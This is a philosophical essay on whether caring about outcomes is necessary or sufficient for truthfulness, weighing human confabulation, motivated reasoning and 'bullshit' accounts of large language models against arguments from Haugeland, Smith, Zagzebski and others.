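# Human Confabulation and the Claim That Caring Secures Truthfulness

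## The claim about caring, the objection to it and the terms both use

Confabulation means giving a false or ungrounded account in good faith. The word comes from psychiatry and neurology, where doctors use it for patients who fill gaps in memory with things that never happened and believe what they are saying. Psychologists also use it for healthy people who explain their own behaviour with reasons that played no part in it.

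Confabulation has lately become part of a dispute about artificial intelligence (AI). Some philosophers make the caring claim, which holds that a speaker can be truthful only if it has concerns of its own, so that being right or wrong matters to it. Those who accept this claim usually conclude that AI systems are indifferent to truth because they have nothing at stake. Critics object that people care a great deal and still confabulate.

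### Why some philosophers say that computers do not care

The best-known form of the caring claim is a remark by the American philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote in 1979 that the trouble with AI is that computers "don't give a damn". He was writing about understanding rather than truth. *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes from Lancaster University, explains that he thought only a being with a sense of self could follow a story about embarrassment or guilt. He linked caring to truth more plainly in a 2006 interview with Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, where he said that a person who did not give a damn about conflicts between theory and observation "couldn't possibly be a scientist".

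Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, took up the idea in his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. Crane (2020) borrowed Haugeland's phrase for the title of his review, *Computers don't give a damn*. Mitchell (2026), in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, quotes Smith's condition that a system must be able to tell right from wrong and "must care about the difference". She adds that today's chatbots have no self for which anything is at stake. Another review, Philosophy Now's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, explains giving a damn as having "skin in the game". This explanation is useful because nobody can observe caring directly, but an experimenter can raise or lower what a person stands to gain or lose.

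The chatbots Mitchell has in mind run on large language models (LLMs). Developers train an LLM on vast amounts of text, and it then builds a reply word by word, estimating which words are likely to come next. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, points out that, as far as anyone knows, no step in this procedure assesses whether the reply is true. ChatGPT outputs that the capital of France is Paris because that pattern of words is far more common in its training text than the same sentence with Berlin. The same procedure also produces falsehoods that look just as plausible. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* recounts how a lawyer got into trouble in 2023 after ChatGPT supplied citations for his legal brief to cases that did not exist.

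*ChatGPT is bullshit* (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024) makes the charge using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true. A liar, by contrast, has to care about the truth enough to deceive someone about it. University of Kent's *Learning from AI's Bullshit* uses politicians to illustrate this difference. Under Frankfurt's definition, a bullshitter can say many true things. The Bachelor's *Humility and Hallucinations* (2026), a column in a college newspaper, accepts this consequence when it calls all LLM output bullshit "even if most of it is in fact true".

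Not everyone who calls LLMs indifferent to truth relies on the claim about caring. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) calls them "not inherently concerned with truth" because they operate entirely within language, which the real world need not constrain. This is an objection about access to the facts, and better access might answer it. The claim about caring is harder to satisfy, because a chatbot with a perfect encyclopaedia would still have nothing to lose.

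### The parity objection

The parity objection to the caring claim is that caring cannot secure truthfulness, because it does not do so in humans. Humans meet the caring condition if anyone does, yet they invent explanations, defend choices they never made and believe what suits them, often because of what they have at stake.

Informal versions of the objection circulate online. *A quick remark on so called hallucinations in LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that people discussing LLM errors usually assume that humans do not confabulate, and calls this misleading. Someone could accept the objection in full and still think that people and chatbots are both untruthful, so it is not a defence of AI.

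### Truthfulness, reliability and sincerity

Both sides need "truthfulness" to include reliability, which is how often what someone believes or says is true, and sincerity, which is saying what one believes.

Either part can fail without the other. A man who directs a stranger to the bus station, not knowing that it moved last spring, is sincere but sends her the wrong way. A salesman thinks his firm's safety warnings are nonsense but recites them to every customer because his employer insists. He is insincere, even though the warnings are correct.

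Writers on AI often use "truthfulness" for only one of its parts, reliability. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025), for example, defines it as the ability to represent information and facts accurately. Sincerity is usually treated as part of honesty. One definition in *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) says that an honest model refrains from statements it does not believe. That definition works only if a model has beliefs, which is disputed. Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, avoid this problem by defining a lie without mentioning belief, as a false statement selected and optimised for the speaker's benefit with little or no optimisation for truth. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) denies that current systems can lie or make truthful claims at all, since a lie requires knowledge of the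 truth.

The claim about caring is much more plausible for sincerity than for reliability. A kitchen thermometer is reliable without caring about anything. To be sincere, a speaker must believe something and speak from that belief. In *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, Broersen (2025) argues that chatbots do not meet the second condition because, although they answer correctly often enough for us to credit them with knowledge, they do not use that knowledge as a basis for what they say. If he is right, a chatbot could become very reliable and still not be sincere.

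Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. A weather forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance of rain on a hundred days is well calibrated if it rains on about seventy of them. *The Polite Liar* (2025) extends the idea to sentences without numbers, so that a flat assertion needs stronger evidence than a hedged one. A speaker can be wrong fairly often and still be well calibrated if they express the right amount of doubt about uncertain answers.

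### Three ways of being untruthful while caring

The parity objection draws on several human failings, and they do not all count against the caring claim in the same way.

Confabulation is the broadest of these terms. A woman walks into the kitchen and her husband asks what she came for. She has forgotten, but the oven is on, and she says she came to check it. She believes her answer. Confabulation doesn't require a wish or interest, only a gap and something plausible to fill it. Even if her answer happened to be true, it would be ungrounded, because it didn't come from any memory of her reasons. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) stresses that confabulating patients are not lying, since they believe their explanations.

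Some engineers now prefer "confabulation" to "hallucination" as the name for an LLM's false output. According to *Confabulation* (2024), the word appeals partly because it does not imply that the model has sensory experiences. But when doctors say a patient confabulates, they also mean that the patient speaks in good faith, and that part of the meaning applies to a model only if the model has beliefs.

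A person shows choice blindness when they are given the option they rejected, told it is the one they chose, and don't report the swap. For example, a diner choosing between tomato and carrot soup orders the tomato. The waiter brings carrot, says it is the soup he ordered, and the diner eats it without comment. If he goes on to explain why he felt like carrot today, he is also confabulating. Alternatively, he may have noticed the swap at once and kept quiet to spare the waiter, which is called covert detection. Someone watching from the next table couldn't tell whether he was mistaken about what he chose or just being polite.

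Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by the wish to reach a particular conclusion. For example, a man who has fallen in love with a house reads a surveyor's report that praises the roof but finds damp in the cellar. He accepts the part about the roof, but begins to wonder how experienced the surveyor is, whether it had rained that week, and whether all old houses are a little damp. These are all fair questions, but he asks them only about the bad news.

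This last failing does the most damage to the claim about caring, because the house buyer's caring causes his error. The woman in the kitchen shows, at most, that caring does not always prevent error. The house buyer is also not a bullshitter in Frankfurt's sense, since he cares very much what the answer is.

### Three kinds of stakes

"Having something at stake" can mean at least three different things, and one example includes all three. A woman has found a lump, her doctor has taken a tissue sample, and she is waiting for the laboratory's diagnosis.

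She has accuracy stakes, which are what a person gains by being right, whatever the answer is. If she knows the lump is cancer, she can get the treatment she needs soon, and if she knows it is harmless, she can avoid an operation.

She also has outcome stakes, which are what a person gains or loses if a particular answer is true. She hopes the lump is harmless. Her health depends on what is in the tissue, and nothing she believes while she waits will change the result.

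Belief stakes are what a person gains by holding or voicing a belief, whether or not it is true. A woman waiting for a test result on a lump will sleep tonight if she can persuade herself that it is harmless. If she cheerfully says so at dinner, her family will relax and stop asking. She gets these benefits before the result arrives, even if she is wrong.

In her case, the accuracy stakes give her a reason to telephone the clinic first thing in the morning, and the belief stakes give her a reason to leave the letter unopened for a day or two. Outcome stakes alone give her no reason to hold any particular belief, but they may still influence her thinking, because people easily slide from hoping that something is true to expecting it. If the suspected disease were more serious, all three would probably grow together. Whether a person who cares more will be closer to the truth therefore depends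 on what they care about and which stakes influence them more.

Defenders of the caring claim generally have accuracy stakes in mind. Epoché's *Heidegger's Bots* (2023), an essay on Haugeland and the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, argues that we harm our own possibilities when we get things wrong. That is true of the woman with the lump, but it leaves out her interest in a good night's sleep, which she might get by believing the lump is harmless.

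### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A condition is necessary for something if the thing cannot happen without it, and sufficient if its presence guarantees the thing. Oxygen is necessary for an ordinary wood fire but not sufficient, because logs can be too wet to light. Being a sparrow is sufficient for being a bird but not necessary, because ducks are also birds.

The caring claim is that a speaker can be truthful *only if* it cares, which makes caring a necessary condition. Haugeland's remark about scientists has the same form. *Haugeland's understanding* (Lemelin, 2025) also makes a claim of necessity, though about understanding rather than truthfulness: care and the capacity for responsibility are "the conditions of possibility" for understanding. A person who cares and still confabulates shows only that caring is not sufficient for truthfulness, so the parity objection fails as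 a simple refutation of the caring claim.

The objection does better against the inference people often go on to make, that caring is sufficient for truthfulness. *Heidegger's Bots* contains the sentence "Our concern for the future compels us to get the world right". If concern does compel us, it is sufficient, and one person who cares and gets the world wrong is enough to refute that. A more modest thesis is that caring makes truthfulness more likely. Single cases cannot confirm or refute this thesis. Testing it requires comparing how often people are right when they have more or less at stake, and taking into account what those stakes are.

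A counterexample to the claim that caring is necessary for truthfulness would be the reverse of a confabulating human: a speaker that is truthful but cares about nothing. Fisher reports a small episode of this kind. In October 2023 ChatGPT gave her a detailed account of the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond, complete with photographers and a good-natured smile. In November it answered the same prompt by stating that there was no record of such an incident. It seemed to her that the system had begun to check its output, though she did not know what had changed. It is implausible that ChatGPT had started to care about Major in the meantime. A single prompt is very weak evidence of reliability, however, and no evidence of sincerity.

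### What each kind of evidence can contribute

Formal models describe how a given mixture of stakes would affect the beliefs of an agent that follows stated rules. They can show that caring could lead a rational or nearly rational agent away from the truth, and under what conditions, but not whether people resemble that agent.

Case reports of patients are strong evidence against the claim that caring is sufficient for truthfulness, because one clear counterexample refutes it. But the patients usually have brain damage, so a defender of the claim can say that illness has broken the normal connection between caring and getting things right. That reply does not apply to experiments in which healthy people explain their own choices. If the choices are trivial, however, a defender can say that the participants may not have cared much about them. These experiments also have to account for covert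 detection.

Experiments on motivated reasoning can randomly assign which conclusion a person would like to be true, which separates the effect of wanting an answer from differences in prior knowledge. Experiments that pay for correct answers or penalise wrong ones vary accuracy stakes, and they come closest to a direct test of the modest thesis. They can also help show whether a person believed a false answer or only liked saying it, because people tend to drop answers they don't believe when giving them costs money.

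Experimenters can't put a participant's marriage or life savings at stake. Surveys and field records include people who do have that much to lose, but nobody assigned their stakes at random, so they may differ from other people in other ways too.

All this human evidence bears on whether caring is sufficient for truthfulness, or at least helps. Testing whether caring is necessary requires speakers who don't care about anything, and AI systems are such speakers if the caring claim is right about them. If such a system matched careful people for accuracy and calibration, that would show that reliability does not require caring. Showing that sincerity does not require it would take evidence about what the system internally represents as true and whether its output follows from that.

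## Philosophical arguments for and against tying truthfulness to caring

Philosophers who support the caring claim argue for it in different ways, and the parity objection weakens some of their arguments more than others. Haugeland's case is the most detailed, and it changed a good deal between 1979 and 1998.

### Haugeland on caring about oneself

In 1979 Haugeland tied understanding to caring about oneself. Lemelin quotes his conclusion that only a being that "cares about who it is" can read. One of Haugeland's supporting examples, given in Lancaster University's notes, is about a friend whose tame rat followed her around campus. When a dog frightened the rat, it ran up the leg of her jeans and she had to let them down, "very sheepishly", in front of passers-by. German has different words for "sheepish" depending on whether someone is simple, stupid or bashful. Haugeland thought a translator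 could choose correctly only by appreciating her embarrassment, and that this takes a sense of self.

Haugeland's view has held up poorly as a prediction about machines. Lemelin accepts that LLMs now handle the kind of ambiguous sentences that computers couldn't in Haugeland's day. When he gave ChatGPT "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet", it identified the raincoat as the wet thing and explained why. He still denies that a machine with the same output as a person is doing the same thing, because he thinks caring changes the whole nature of an ability rather than adding a part to it. On this account, no test of output can refute Haugeland's view, but its supporters can no longer cite hallucinations in its favour, because wrong answers are no better evidence of whether an LLM understands than right ones are.

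Another of Haugeland's examples is in tension with the idea that caring keeps people truthful. Ralph asks Lucifer why God threw him out of heaven. Lucifer sits on a rock and has Ralph praise him for hours, until Ralph gets bored and suggests taking turns. Lucifer sighs, "That's all I said." According to the Lancaster notes, we get the joke because we have felt guilt and know the temptation to pass off something serious as trivial. So the concern for oneself that Haugeland thought necessary for understanding is also a motive for being untruthful.

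### Haugeland on commitment and error

In "Truth and Rule-Following", an essay from his 1998 collection *Having Thought*, Haugeland tried to explain how it is possible to be wrong about something. Suppose a hiker says "deer" whenever she sees a deer, and also whenever she sees a cow a long way off. She seems obviously wrong about the cows, but someone could insist that by "deer" she just means "deer or distant cow", in which case she is never wrong. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*, a critical paper on the collection, uses an example of this kind to explain Haugeland's answer.

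1. No single sighting can show itself to be mistaken. The hiker says "deer" at the gate and "cow" when she gets closer, and so far the two do not conflict.
2. They conflict once she also holds that deer do not turn into cows. Haugeland calls this kind of rule a constitutive standard, because it settles what is possible for the things in question. Her many close-up sightings of a cow can now outweigh the one distant sighting of a deer.
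3. The standard works only if she is committed to it. If she dropped it whenever two sightings clashed, nothing would ever count as a mistake.
4. Being committed means refusing to put up with a clash. She has to find out what went wrong and fix it, or else give up that whole way of describing animals.
5. So a creature that is committed to nothing can't get anything wrong, and for the same reason can't get anything right.

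Haugeland did not think that agreement with other people could replace commitment. If everyone in a village greets people by bowing, their agreement makes bowing the correct greeting there, but they could still all be wrong about what is standing in the field.

This argument for the caring claim is much stronger than the one from embarrassment because it applies to truth in general, but it has several weak points. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* objects that Haugeland leaves no room for the standards themselves to be wrong. If every cat turned out to be a robot, he would have to conclude that there had never been any cats, though it seems more natural to say that we had been wrong about cats. The paper also makes a point similar to the parity objection. Haugeland treats rationality as a constitutive standard for having beliefs, but almost everyone has inconsistent beliefs.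 If falling short of the standard meant having no beliefs, hardly anyone would have any.

In *Giving a Damn*, a review of a 2017 collection of essays on Haugeland, Pedersen reports a different worry from the philosopher Bennett Helm. A chess player who makes an illegal move could claim to have committed himself to other rules that allow it. Helm concludes that private commitment is not enough for objective truth, which also requires people who hold one another responsible for their beliefs.

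The most direct challenge comes from philosophers who explain error without mentioning commitment. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, illustrate this approach with a frog. A state in the frog's brain responds to flies and occasionally to bees. The response to a bee is an error because evolution selected that state for its role in detecting flies, and the frog doesn't need to be committed to anything. Millière and Buckner also report an argument that the later training of chatbots, in which people rank the answers, can have a similar effect on LLMs, since it favours internal states that help to produce factually accurate output. If a history of selection is enough to make something right or wrong, step 3 of Haugeland's argument fails. Haugeland could answer that the frog never finds out that it was wrong and never tries to correct its mistake. That is true,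 but it doesn't show that the frog made no mistake, which is what his argument requires.

### Zagzebski, Williams and Smith

The American philosopher Linda Zagzebski (2004) argues in *Epistemic Value and the Primacy of What We Care About* that caring about anything entails caring about knowledge in that area. A gardener who cares about her roses therefore cares whether the black spots on their leaves are a disease. This commits her to forming her beliefs about roses conscientiously, and the demand is stricter in some situations than in others. Zagzebski also holds that such demands arise only from caring. A being that cared about nothing could believe anything on any grounds without doing wrong by its own standards.

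Her argument is hard to refute with examples of human failure, because it concludes that caring places a demand on people, and people often fail to meet demands. The house buyer who dismisses the surveyor's remarks about damp has a reason to find out about the cellar because he loves the house, but he ignores that reason. Her argument doesn't show, however, that a being under no demand would be unreliable. A kitchen thermometer can be reliable even though nothing demands conscientiousness of it.

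In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), the English philosopher Bernard Williams describes two virtues of truth, accuracy and sincerity. Accuracy corresponds roughly to reliability, but it also includes the effort people put into being right. Some obstacles to finding things out are in the world. Others are in the investigator, such as laziness and wishful thinking, and an accurate person resists them.

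Williams was not writing about machines, but his account of accuracy suggests why someone might say that a chatbot cannot have this virtue. A man who hates the taste of wine shows no self-control when he refuses a glass. Similarly, a system with no wishes shows no accuracy, in Williams's sense, when it avoids wishful thinking. It doesn't follow that the system is less reliable, just as guests who need a driver may prefer the man who hates wine to one who has to resist it.

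Smith's 2019 book distinguishes reckoning, which is calculation with representations, from judgment, which involves holding those representations answerable to the world. A route planner whose map shows a bridge that a flood has washed away can still calculate the shortest route across that bridge. A driver who arrives at the river sees that the map is wrong and stops, because she has to deal with the actual river. Smith thinks this kind of judgment requires a commitment to the world that current AI systems lack.

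A car with a camera would also stop at the river. Smith could reply that the car has only compared one representation with another, and that neither is *about* anything for the car. But the driver also has only her eyes and her map to go on, so the difference must lie in what she takes herself to be answerable to. Smith's reply therefore depends on Haugeland's idea of commitment, which raises the same question of whether selection or design could take the place of commitment.

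### Concern that comes from staying alive

Supporters of the enactive view, among them the biologist Francisco Varela and the philosopher Evan Thompson, give caring a biological basis. They often cite a bacterium swimming towards sugar. Sugar is chemically just a molecule, and it becomes food only in relation to an organism that needs it. The bacterium must keep rebuilding itself from materials around it or die, so some things are good for it and others are bad. In this view, concern began with such organisms, long before brains evolved, and human caring developed from it. A computer does not have to rebuild itself to keep existing, so by the same reasoning nothing is good or bad for it.

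The enactivist view is easier to study than Haugeland's, because biologists can observe how an organism keeps itself alive, whereas existential commitment is hard to observe even in people. But its connection to truthfulness is weaker, because a bacterium that needs sugar has something at stake yet makes no claims and follows no standards of evidence. An enactivist who wants to support the caring claim has to explain how such a need develops into a concern for being right.

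### Bullshit and chatbots

The charge that chatbots bullshit relies on the caring claim in a different way, since it starts from a lack of caring. Fisher (2024) sets out four features of bullshitting in Frankfurt's account. Bullshitters are indifferent to whether what they say is true and to what their audience believes about the subject, but they intend the audience to think that they are not bullshitting. The fourth feature is that bullshitting is incompatible with lying. Fisher's example is a politician who tells a town that its people make it wonderful. He does not know or care whether they do, or care whether anyone is convinced, as long as he seems sincere. Frankfurt thought bullshit a "greater enemy of the truth than lies are", because liars at least attend to the truth.

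A chatbot may have no intentions, so it is hard to call it a bullshitter if bullshitting requires an intention to seem sincere. *ChatGPT is bullshit* addresses this problem by distinguishing two kinds of bullshit. Soft bullshit requires only a lack of concern for the truth. Hard bullshit also requires an attempt to mislead people about the speaker's aims. Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit. More tentatively, they suggest that it may also be hard bullshit if ChatGPT's design gives it intentions, because its designers built it to seem concerned with truth.

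Their article in Scientific American gives two reasons for calling chatbots' output bullshit, that chatbots "cannot care" and that nothing in the way they work checks whether the text is true. The first reason could hold without the second, because an engineer could add a check to a system that cares about nothing. The article does not settle whether that system's output would still be bullshit.

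Fisher thinks the check is what matters. She first raises a problem for the idea of soft bullshit. Hicks, Humphries and Slater count a speaker as indifferent to the truth if it has no attitude to it, so a mindless machine would qualify automatically. But it is not clear that a mindless machine says anything at all. Wind in the trees can sound like "shhh", but it isn't telling anyone to be quiet, and we don't call it bullshit.

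She therefore proposes a definition of "mindless bullshitting" that requires neither a speaker nor an attitude. A system bullshits in this sense if it responds to a request for facts with content that it has not assessed for truth. An LLM that only generates likely words meets the definition, but one that looks up the answer in an outside source, or checks its draft against such a source, does not. Her example is a ChatGPT add-on that passed questions, such as the distance between two cities, to the calculating system Wolfram|Alpha. She thinks the source need not be a good one, just as people who believe an unreliable newspaper are not bullshitting when they repeat what it says.

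If Fisher's account is right, a chatbot can stop being indifferent to truth, in the sense that makes bullshit dangerous, without coming to care about anything. A defender of the caring claim could reply that the concern belongs to the engineers who added the check. That may well be so, but the claim then requires only that somebody involved cares, when it originally required the speaker to have concerns of its own.

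Her definition also has an odd result if it applies to people, a possibility she leaves open. The woman in the kitchen would be bullshitting, despite being sincere, because she answered her husband's request for facts without assessing her answer. Either confabulation is a kind of mindless bullshitting, or people need a different definition from machines. Both options make it hard to use bullshit to draw a sharp line between them. Researchers have also begun to measure indifference to truth in language models directly.

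### The parity objection in numbered premises

Against the idea that caring is sufficient for truthfulness, the parity objection runs like this.

1. If caring is sufficient for truthfulness, everyone who cares is truthful.
2. People care about many things, often including the very matter they are talking about.
3. People nevertheless invent explanations, defend choices they never made and believe what suits them.
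4. Therefore, caring is not sufficient for truthfulness.

The conclusion follows directly. It is consistent with the views of all the philosophers discussed so far, though it contradicts some popular statements of the caring claim.

To reach the further conclusion that caring is not necessary for truthfulness, the objector has to add at least one of these premises:

- 5a. Something that has no concerns can be truthful.
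- 5b. When people are truthful, their concerns add nothing. The same evidence, memory and checking would have made them truthful anyway.

The claim that concerns add nothing (5b) looks false at first, since people often check things *because* they care. An accountant adds up a column twice because she would hate to send a client the wrong figure. The objector can reply that the second addition made the figure right and her dread only prompted her to do it, since a spreadsheet recalculates every total without dreading anything. But this defence of 5b uses the spreadsheet as an example of something that gets the answer right without concerns, so it depends on 5a, at least as far as reliability goes.

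The argument about necessity therefore depends on whether something without concerns can be truthful. Thermometers and spreadsheets show that such a thing can be reliable about a narrow range of subjects. Fisher's checks and the training process that Millière and Buckner describe are reasons to think an LLM could be reliable about a much wider range, but neither shows that it could be sincere.

### The complaint about double standards

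Some philosophers see the caring claim as part of a wider habit of holding AI to standards that people don't meet. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) call one version of this habit the game of lacks, in which a critic names something ChatGPT lacks and concludes that it can't have beliefs or understand anything. One of the eight examples they discuss is that ChatGPT has no concept of truth, to which they reply that it aims at truth. Another is that it has no well-being, so nothing is better or worse for it, which is very close to saying that it has nothing at stake.

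Cappelen and Dever also object to treating mistakes as evidence that a speaker has no mind. Children make things up, give irrelevant answers and refuse to defend what they say, and nobody doubts that they have thoughts and plans. Aliens with perfect memories who discovered that humans can't recall everything that happened 742 days ago would be wrong to conclude that humans have no minds.

Cameron Buckner made a related criticism of research on animals. In a 2013 paper he introduced the word "anthropofabulation" for two combined errors, defining a mental ability by how humans do it and overestimating how well they do it. For example, a researcher might deny that a chimpanzee understands other minds because it fails a test, while assuming without testing that people in the same position would pass. Buckner has since extended the criticism to comparisons between people and AI.

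The complaint that critics forget how often people make things up is fair against someone who cites a chatbot's made-up legal cases as proof that chatbots are indifferent to truth. It is much less effective against Hicks, Humphries and Slater, who say that a chatbot is bullshitting even when it is right. Their charge depends on how the chatbot produces its output, so comparing its errors with people's does not answer it.

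Haugeland's later work is more open to objection because its standard for caring is so demanding. Lemelin explains that Haugeland's model of a person who gives a damn is a revolutionary scientist, who will abandon the theory on which her career rests if it stops working. Very few people, even scientists, live like that. Lemelin answers that understanding requires only the *capacity* for this sort of responsibility, which people have even if they seldom use it. Ordinary people can meet that standard, but since most people's behaviour shows so little sign of the capacity, it is harder to say how we know that a machine lacks it.

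### Whether people care about truth at all

The American philosopher Stephen Stich challenges the caring claim in *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990) by doubting that most people, on reflection, would care whether their beliefs are true. One of his examples is a man called Harry, who has a true belief about when his flight leaves, catches it and dies when it crashes. If he had wrongly believed that it left an hour later, he would have missed it and lived, so a false belief would have served his wish to stay alive better than the true one.

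Stich also has a more technical argument. To call a belief true, we need a way of matching brain states to statements about the world. He thinks that many such ways are possible and that we have no special reason to prefer the one we use. Once people see this, he argues, they have little reason to value true beliefs for their own sake.

If Stich is right, Zagzebski is wrong that caring about something entails caring about knowledge of it, but the case of Harry is not enough to show this. Another *true* belief, that the plane was going to crash, would have saved Harry just as well, and if he had known that such a fact was available, he would have wanted to know it above anything else. The case does show that adding one true belief to an incomplete picture can make a person worse off. The technical argument is a more fundamental challenge, but someone who accepts it has given up on truth as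 a goal for both people and machines, and would have little reason to use either the caring claim or the parity objection.

Friendship poses a more ordinary problem for Zagzebski. In "Friendship and Belief" (2004), Simon Keller argues that being a good friend can require believing things the evidence doesn't support. In his example, a woman is about to read her poems in public, and her friend should come ready to think well of them, though a stranger in the audience should judge them impartially. Sarah Stroud's "Epistemic Partiality in Friendship" (2006) makes a similar case about gossip. Suppose a colleague tells you that your closest friend screamed at a waiter. You'll probably look for another explanation, ask how much the colleague saw, and end up thinking better of your friend than a stranger would. Stroud thinks this is part of being a friend, even though it conflicts with ordinary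 standards of evidence.

Zagzebski argues that such conflicts can't be settled by asking whether your friend or the truth matters more to you, since caring about your friend already includes caring about the truth about her. She has a point, because a man who can't believe that his friend drinks too much can't give her much help. Friends also know each other well, and a good opinion of someone may rest on years of evidence that a stranger doesn't have. But this evidence explains only part of the bias. If you would question a story against your friend more closely than an equally doubtful one in her favour, as Stroud and Keller would say a good friend does, the distortion comes from caring about her rather than from knowing her well. Experiments on wanted conclusions can test whether people really treat unwelcome claims this way.

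### The reply that caring makes errors the speaker's own

A defender of the caring claim can accept every human failing on the objector's list and reply that caring is meant to make an error count as the speaker's *own* failure, not to guarantee truth. When a thermometer reads ten degrees too high, we blame the manufacturer or the person who dropped it, not the thermometer. But a biologist who ignores a result that nobody can reproduce has failed at something she was trying to do. Lemelin uses a biologist to make this kind of point, which fits steps 3 and 4 of Haugeland's argument well.

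The reply succeeds against the parity objection. People who confabulate do not undermine it, because only someone who can fail can confabulate. For example, when the woman's husband finds the scissors she had come for, she can recognise that she was wrong about the oven and laugh at herself.

The appeal to owning one's errors is less successful as a defence of the original claim. Truthfulness consists of reliability and sincerity, and owning one's errors is neither. A person can be right about nearly everything and say just what he thinks, yet refuse to take responsibility for his few mistakes. Adding ownership to the definition of truthfulness would make caring necessary for it, but only because we had defined it that way.

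The reply also has a practical consequence that some of its supporters may not like. If caring has to do with whose failure an error is, then a chatbot's lack of concern helps us decide whom to hold responsible for its errors, but not how many to expect. It is therefore no reason to distrust a chatbot's answer about train times, for example. Scientific American's article warns that treating chatbots as agents could shift the blame for their mistakes away from the people who program and use them. The reply is still useful because it would explain why the blame belongs with those people.

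### The reply that people care about the wrong things

The other reply is that caring distorts belief only when people care about something besides the truth. The house buyer wanted the house, and Stroud's loyal friend wants her friend to be innocent. If they had cared only about being right, they would have followed the evidence. The caring claim should therefore be that a truthful speaker has to care about *truth*. Human bias is no objection to that, because it shows what happens when other concerns outweigh concern for the truth.

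This fits Williams, who describes accuracy as resistance to such concerns, and Haugeland's later work, where the commitment is to getting things right. But it does not fit every case. The woman in the kitchen has no obvious reason to want it to be true that she came to check the oven. Perhaps she wanted to have *some* answer, but if any wish can count as the cause of a confabulation, the reply becomes impossible to test.

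It also weakens the argument against chatbots. That argument was that people, unlike machines, have something at stake, such as their health, house and friends. If these are as likely to mislead people as to help them, a chatbot's lack of them is not clearly a disadvantage. A defender of the argument has to show that nothing can care about truth unless it also cares about other things, such as its own life or who it is. Zagzebski offers the beginnings of a case for this, since she thinks the value of knowledge always comes from something else we care about. But if she is right, nobody cares about truth alone, and people can never fully separate the concern that keeps them honest from the concerns that mislead them.

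The reply causes most trouble for the enactive view. If concern comes from an organism's need to stay alive, truth matters to the organism only as far as it helps with that, and it doesn't always help. A rabbit that bolts at every rustle in the grass is wrong nearly every time, because it is usually the wind, but it will outlive a rabbit that waits to find out. The nervous rabbit's false alarms can't be blamed on distraction from its real concern, because that concern is staying alive and the false alarms serve it very well.

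An enactivist could say that human beings have developed a concern for truth beyond the need to survive, perhaps through talking to one another and having to answer for what they say. That is plausible, and close to what Helm thinks was missing from Haugeland's account. But then a community that corrects its members ties people to the truth, rather than the need to survive. A community can also reward people for believing what everyone else believes.

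## Models of how stakes shape belief

Economists and evolutionary psychologists have built formal models of how stakes affect what people believe and do. None implies that higher stakes always bring beliefs closer to the truth.

### Beliefs that are cheap to get wrong

Economists used to explain voters' mistakes by "rational ignorance". One vote almost never matters, so few people find it worthwhile to study trade policy. In *Rational Ignorance versus Rational Irrationality*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2001) argues that this explains too little, because a lack of information makes guesses less precise but does not push them in one direction. When people guess how many sweets are in a jar, some guess far too high and others far too low, and most admit that they are guessing. Political and religious beliefs, by contrast, tend to be skewed in one direction, and people hold them with great confidence.

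Caplan calls his own explanation "rational irrationality". People find some beliefs more appealing than others, and they treat false but appealing beliefs like any other good, taking more when the price is low. The price is whatever a person loses by acting on the belief. Caplan's examples in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* include a nationalist who enjoys thinking that foreign goods are junk and a surgeon who is proud of how well he operates when drunk. Acting on these beliefs, the nationalist loses some money when he shops, but the surgeon would lose his career. With many errors, people lose nothing. For example, someone who thinks that the American Civil War came before the American Revolution is unaffected by the mistake unless she has to take a history exam.

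A mistaken vote has almost no expected cost to the voter. Suppose policy A would leave her $10,000 better off than policy B, and she mistakenly votes for B. The mistake costs her $10,000 only if her vote decides the result. If the chance of that is one in ten million, the expected cost is a tenth of a cent. Even if policy A were worth ten million dollars more to her than policy B, the expected cost would be one dollar. She would then have enormous outcome stakes but trivial accuracy stakes, so she could believe whatever she liked at little expected cost to herself.

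This sum includes only the voter's own gain. If ten million other people each had $10,000 at stake, and she cared about each of them as much as about herself, the expected cost of her mistake would be about $10,000. Concern for other people could therefore give a voter a reason to get things right that self-interest does not.

Caplan argues that people can choose a false belief without first knowing that it is false. By default they believe what feels best, and they start checking when a mistake would hurt them. His students get angry when he tells them that pushing up wages causes unemployment, but none of them asks for a million dollars a year on a job application. A man may be "sure" that world poverty will get worse until someone asks him to bet on it at ten to one. Caplan thinks such a man is usually sincere, and that the offer makes him think again.

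Critics reply that ordinary ignorance explains as much. *The Irrelevance of Economic Theory to Understanding Economic Ignorance* objects that Caplan assumes without evidence that emotion or ideology causes voters' mistakes about economics. Cato Unbound's *Irrationality, or Just Plain Ignorance?* (2006) describes a conference at which economists who thought foreign aid disastrous attributed Scandinavian support for it to unsavoury motives, such as wanting to feel good. Supporters who had never heard the economists' case would not need such a motive to favour aid.

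The critics have a point, because ignorance can also cause systematic errors. Many people expect a heavy stone to fall much faster than a light one, and it is hard to see what pleasure they get from thinking so. A bias that most people share therefore does not by itself show that they like the belief.

### Pleasant anticipation and bad decisions

Caplan does not explain why a belief is enjoyable. *Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) focuses on one source of enjoyment, looking forward to things.

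1. A person's happiness today depends partly on what she expects to happen later, so overrating her chances makes her happier now.
2. She acts on her beliefs. If she overrates an investment, she puts too much money into it.
3. What happens next depends on the true probabilities, so on average her optimism leaves her with worse results.
4. Her "optimal" beliefs are the ones that make her happiest on average over her whole life, counting both the pleasure of looking forward and what she actually gets.

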